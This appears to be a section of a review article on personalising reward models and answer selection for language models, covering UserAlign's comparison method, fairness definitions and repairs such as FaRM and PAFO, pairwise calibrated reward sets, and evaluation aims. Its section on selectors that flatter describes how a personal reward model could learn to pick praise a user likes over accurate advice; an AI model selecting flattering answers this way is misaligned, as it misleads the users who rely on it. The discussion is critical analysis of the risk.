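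This is the Bradley-Terry model for one person. The method has four steps:

1. The language model writes a fixed pool of answers to the user's question.
2. The system fits θ to the user's choices so far and takes the highest-scoring answer as the favourite.
3. It looks for the rival that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any weights that still fit those choices.
4. If that margin is no larger than a threshold ε, the system shows the favourite. Otherwise the user chooses between the two answers, and the system returns to step 2.

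UserAlign assumes that users never make mistakes, so it discards all weights that contradict even one choice. A more cautious version allows for mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues prove that the cautious version's final answer is very likely to be within ε of the best in the pool, but the proof does not cover the faster version. At strict settings, the cautious version had not finished when they stopped it at 199 comparisons.

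Most of the tests simulated users by having GPT-4o-mini choose between answers while playing a briefly described persona, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic platform games. The win rates below are for ε = 0 and show how often the persona preferred the selected answer to the model's temperature-0 answer.

| Task | Pool size | Average comparisons | Win rate | Win rate of a random answer from the pool |
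|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 58.7% |
| General questions | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 51.7% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 40.7% |

These numbers of comparisons are not small, since a user whose choices are consistent can find the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons by comparing each winner with the next answer. UserAlign saves effort only when it stops early. With ε at 0.5, it needed 5.0 comparisons for general questions and won 84.8% of the time.

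The same simple procedure may also do about as well as UserAlign when both stop early. In a test with 1,000 candidate answers about food, UserAlign won 87% of the time after 5 comparisons, 91% after 10 and 97% after 20. With the simple procedure, which keeps the winner of each comparison, the user would see 6, 11 or 21 answers. If the temperature-0 answer is as likely as any of these to be the user's favourite, the best of them would beat it 86%, 92% or 95% of the time. Pădurean and colleagues did not test this procedure. They compared UserAlign with a method that asks about random pairs, which uses the user's choices less efficiently.

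They also recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Half played a persona, and the other half followed their own tastes. The table shows the results for the second group.

| Task and number of comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs | Random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
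| Images, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Real people clearly benefited from choosing, since a random answer from the pool won less than half the time. The evidence that UserAlign asks better questions is weaker. Each figure in the first two columns comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences for images could easily be due to chance. The win rates are also averages over all participants, so they don't show whether some groups gained less.

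The egg example has only two kinds of answer, so the system could determine which group's score to use from one comparison.

### Three definitions of a fair reward model

Many users will not want to answer questions before they get a reply, so the system still needs a reward model that predicts their choices. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, call such a model fair if it agrees equally often with every demographic group. They turned PRISM participants' ratings into pairs and calculated how often a reward model ranked each pair as the participant had. Their measure of unfairness is

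disparity = highest agreement rate of any group − lowest agreement rate of any group

Across nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the disparity averaged 11.6 percentage points for religion, 5.9 for location, 5.8 for ethnicity, 3.7 for age and 2.5 for gender.

The measure exaggerates differences for traits with many small groups. Even if a reward model served everyone equally well, the gap expected by chance between the best and worst of ten equally sized groups would be 1.8 times the gap among three. One reward model's 10.1-point disparity for religion was not statistically significant. The ranking of traits is therefore less certain than the finding that agreement differs between some groups.

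Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, apply the same idea to individuals. They call a model fair if it predicts every user's preferences with the same error, whatever those preferences are. They measure unfairness with the error for the worst-served user and with indices that economists use for income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all errors are equal. Their data are ratings of generated images, street views and jokes, not chatbot answers.

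*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair reward model using the idea of a Pareto improvement from economics. One reward model improves on another if it serves at least one group better and no group worse. A reward model is fair if no such improvement on it is possible.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose a reward model predicts the majority's choices with 90% accuracy and the minority's with 70%. Reducing the majority's accuracy to 70% would make the model perfectly fair by the equal-agreement standard without benefiting anyone. Raising it from 90% to 95% would be a Pareto improvement, even though the gap between the groups would grow.

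### What equal treatment costs

Li and colleagues also propose a repair called FaRM. They start with answers to controversial questions that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of different groups, and find pairs that the reward model scores very differently. Further training then minimises

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term brings the two scores closer together. The second keeps the reward model's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

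FaRM reduced the average disparity from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. Averaged over four benchmark categories, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 60.8% in the first model and from 90.9% to 82.3% in the second, whose error rate nearly doubled. This loss of general ability is hard to dismiss, although Li and colleagues call it slight. They also chose λ using the test data, so the reported trade-off looks somewhat better than a developer should expect.

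Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the reward model had served poorly and could fall slightly for groups it had served well, often majorities. The method's use of equal scores is appropriate when two answers express different values, but not when one contains a factual error. Training on such a pair would teach the reward model to ignore the error, which would affect everyone who relies on it to reject bad answers.

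An inequality index can improve while users are worse off. In the jokes test, Gowaikar and colleagues tried several ways of rescaling people's ratings before training. With one of them, Mehestan, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.14 to 0.10, but the average error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the difference between the best- and worst-served users widened from 0.76 to 2.19. The Gini coefficient fell because it divides differences between users by the average error, which had more than tripled. Rescaling may also have changed the units of the error, so these figures cannot show how much worse the predictions became, but they are poor evidence that anyone benefited.

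PAFO tries to help the minority without this kind of loss:

1. A personalised reward model trains on everyone's comparisons. It reads a code for the user and examples of answers that the user liked before.
2. A copy continues training on the minority's comparisons alone and becomes a specialist.
3. A final reward model starts as a copy of the specialist and trains on everyone's data. For each pair, it learns to match the score difference given by the model for that user's group, as well as the user's actual choice.
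4. In use, the final model reads the user's code and history but needs no group label.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each user's preferences are a different weighting of ten existing reward models, and the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are least like the others'. In DSP, 60% of users want academic answers, 25% want business-like ones, and three groups of 5% want other styles. The table shows how often each reward model predicted users' choices correctly.

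| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

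PAFO improved the minority's accuracy by nearly 5 points on each dataset compared with the ordinary personalised model, without lowering the majority's. Giving the minority extra weight produced part of this gain but lowered the DSP majority's accuracy by 2 points. Most of the improvement over the unpersonalised model came from personalisation, although two other personalised methods reached only 31% to 34% accuracy for the DSP minority.

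The Personal-LLM result is based on little data. Its minority group has 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so the gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 300. The DSP gain is based on about five times as many pairs. Every test user had also supplied training data, so the experiment does not show how well PAFO would work for a new user.

Li, Gowaikar, Zhao and their colleagues all measured the scoring model's predictions. Their results do not show which answers best-of-N would select or whether users would like them.

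### Reward models that reproduce a split of opinion

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the short answer about the egg and 30% prefer the detailed one. A single reward model records this split only in the size of its score lead, which best-of-N ignores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes keeping several reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the reward models that prefer an answer have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. For the egg, one model with weight 0.7 that prefers the short answer and another with weight 0.3 that prefers the detailed one would do. The calibration error is the average over pairs of

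(total weight of reward models preferring y₁ − share of raters preferring y₁)²

Any single ranking has an error of at least 0.3², or 0.09, on this pair.

The reward models need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose that on a second question, 70% of raters prefer plain wording to jargon. One calibrated set has two models, one with weight 0.7 that gives short, plain answers the highest reward and one with weight 0.3 that gives detailed answers with jargon the highest reward. Another set has three models, which favor short, plain answers (weight 0.4), short answers with jargon (0.3), and detailed, plain answers (0.3). Both sets reproduce the two votes, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which set resembles the population.

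Training requires several raters for each pair but no record of who they were:

1. The first reward model learns to match the share of raters who preferred each answer.
2. The developer calculates how far the current set is from the observed share on each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on these remaining errors and joins the set.
4. The developer recalculates all the weights and repeats the process until the error on held-out pairs stops falling.

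On four datasets, two to four reward models were usually enough to beat the lowest error possible with any single ranking, and the gains tapered off at about six. The paper also proves that a set of about 1/(4ε) reward models with an error of at most ε always exists. Five models are enough for an error of 0.05, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 22 percentage points, and 25 are enough for a miss of 10 points. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce such a set.

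The system still has to choose an answer. It can show each reward model's favourite, use the one that best fits the user's request, or draw one at random according to the weights. Suppose again that the language model gives a short answer 60% of the time and the system samples four candidates.

| Method of selection | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 97% | 3% | 69% |
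| Reward model drawn at random | 72% | 28% | 59% |
| Reward model matched to the user | 97% | 87% | 94% |

The random draw shows short answers 72% of the time, close to the 70% of people who want them, but it often gives them to people who don't want them. It lowers the average, and the majority loses 25 points. Random selection makes more sense for stories or images, where one user may make many requests and want variety. Showing both favourites satisfies as many people as matching does, but users have to read two answers.

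A set of reward models can match how a population splits on every pair of answers and still get people's first choices wrong in a larger pool. Suppose half of the population ranks three answers about eggs from short to detailed, with the short one first, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50/50, and nobody ranks the medium answer first. Six equally weighted reward models, one for each possible order, would also split every pair 50/50, but two of them would rank the medium answer first. Since best-of-N depends on first choices, it could show many people the medium answer even though nobody likes it best.

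The paper tested selection by having the reward models rank 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, so the answer selected would often depend on the model, but the test did not show that people with different tastes would prefer the different answers.

The paper also proves that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This could exclude dangerous viewpoints, but also minorities. If 10% of people disagreed with everyone else on every pair, a reward model representing them would disagree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model representing the majority. The paper's definition of an outlier could therefore include the minority's model even if the group differed only in preferring long answers.

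### Group labels and small groups

FaRM needs pairs of answers labelled by group, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that privacy or cost may rule out collecting them. Labels can also encourage stereotypes if the system treats everyone of a certain age or religion as wanting the same thing. PAFO reduces the problem by using groups only in training and defining them by how rare their preferences are. Pairwise calibration uses no labels, and UserAlign uses people's feedback on answers instead of their identity. Naming the user's group in the reward model's prompt is not a dependable substitute, because *Reward Model Perspectives* found that such steering was not enough.

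However, a developer who has no labels cannot check whether older or religious users get worse answers. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that labels are most defensible when used to define and audit a population, not to assume a group's viewpoint. A panel of volunteers could supply labels for an audit while the live system stored none. Asking users to compare answers instead still poses a privacy risk, because someone's choices between dinner ideas may reveal their religion or an illness.

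Small groups supply too little data to train reliable reward models of their own, which Mukherjee and colleagues identified as a weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. PAFO's specialist starts from a model trained on everyone, so it only has to learn how the minority differs. Wu and Bodhwani recommend partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards that of the whole population. This reduces noise but can hide a real difference. For example, if 70% of a small group's sample wants detailed answers and 30% of the population does, an estimate halfway between would be 50%.

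UserAlign needs no data from similar people, but the user has to do more work. A session in the human study took about seven and a half minutes, including the final evaluation, and the method starts over with every question. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using a person's earlier choices. Zhao and colleagues' results are encouraging here, since PAFO improved more from the first past example than from the second.

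### When the pool lacks the right answer

A selector can only choose among answers that the language model has written. In one example from Pădurean and colleagues, GPT-4o gave ten answers to the question of what to cook for dinner, of which nine were chicken dishes and one was shrimp. None would have suited a vegetarian. The researchers also asked the model to list different interests that a user might have and to write an answer for each. Those ten answers included a chickpea curry, two vegetable risottos and a tofu stir-fry.

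A larger pool can help if the model sometimes produces the right kind of answer. If each sample has a 5% chance of being suitable, a pool of 4 contains a suitable answer 19% of the time, and a pool of 40 contains one 87% of the time. Hedged sampling, which adds the greedy answer to the pool, protects users from poor samples but does not supply unusual answers. Asking the model for answers to suit different interests is more promising, though its answers may not cover what a particular user wants.

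The same limit applies to the ratings used to train a reward model. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people cannot choose a viewpoint that was missing from the answers they rated. A reward model trained on ratings from a demographically diverse panel can therefore still learn nothing about some of its members' preferences.

### Selectors that flatter

A personal selector learns what a user chooses, which may differ from what is accurate or good for them. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, so a pooled reward model that copied their choices would not strongly favor flattery. A personal one could learn that a particular user likes praise and select it every time. In the UserAlign study, a selection succeeded if the same user preferred the selected answer. That is a reasonable test for dinner ideas and game characters,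 but it would not expose flattery in advice about a business plan.

The system could separate accuracy from taste by first removing answers that fail a common test of accuracy and safety, then using the personal score only to choose among the rest. In the egg example, it would remove answers with wrong cooking times before using the user's taste to choose between short and detailed ones. The common test could still treat groups unequally, as fixed thresholds do when scores differ between languages.

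*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* favours a small set of reward models, partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. A small set lets a system show someone a second viewpoint, but it may contain no model that suits people with rare tastes. For questions about style, where flattery is less of a risk, a fully personal score seems better.

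### Testing whether selection serves people

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for a system when people disagree. It can cover the range of views that people support, follow a stated perspective, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. They treat personalisation as a separate task, because predicting one user's choice does not show that the system represents a wider population.

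Each aim needs its own test:

- **Coverage.** The researcher measures the share of people's views that appear in the answers, and also the share of views in the answers that people actually hold. Without the second figure, a system could score well by inventing opinions.
- **Following a perspective.** The answers must move closer to what the group really wants. Suppose 60% of a group wants detailed answers and the system normally gives them 40% of the time. If naming the group raises this to 90%, the system has responded strongly but is now 30 points out instead of 20.
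- **Matching proportions.** The researcher compares the full distribution of answers and checks for missing ones. If people split 70/20/10 between three answers and the system gives 70/30/0, only 10 points are misplaced, but the answer that one person in ten wants has disappeared.

Wu and Bodhwani also propose that researchers report, at a minimum, their aim, whose preferences define success, how they collected the judgements and candidate answers, how they obtained the model's responses, and which measure tests the claim. Results for subgroups should include the number of people and the uncertainty.

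By this standard, UserAlign has the most direct evidence, because real people judged the selected answers, but the published win rates do not compare groups. PAFO reports results for minorities separately, but its users are simulated. Wu and Bodhwani classify pairwise calibration as an attempt to match a whole population, so a low calibration error does not show that each group is well served. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A system that gave option A to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second would match the population's 50% but get both groups wrong.
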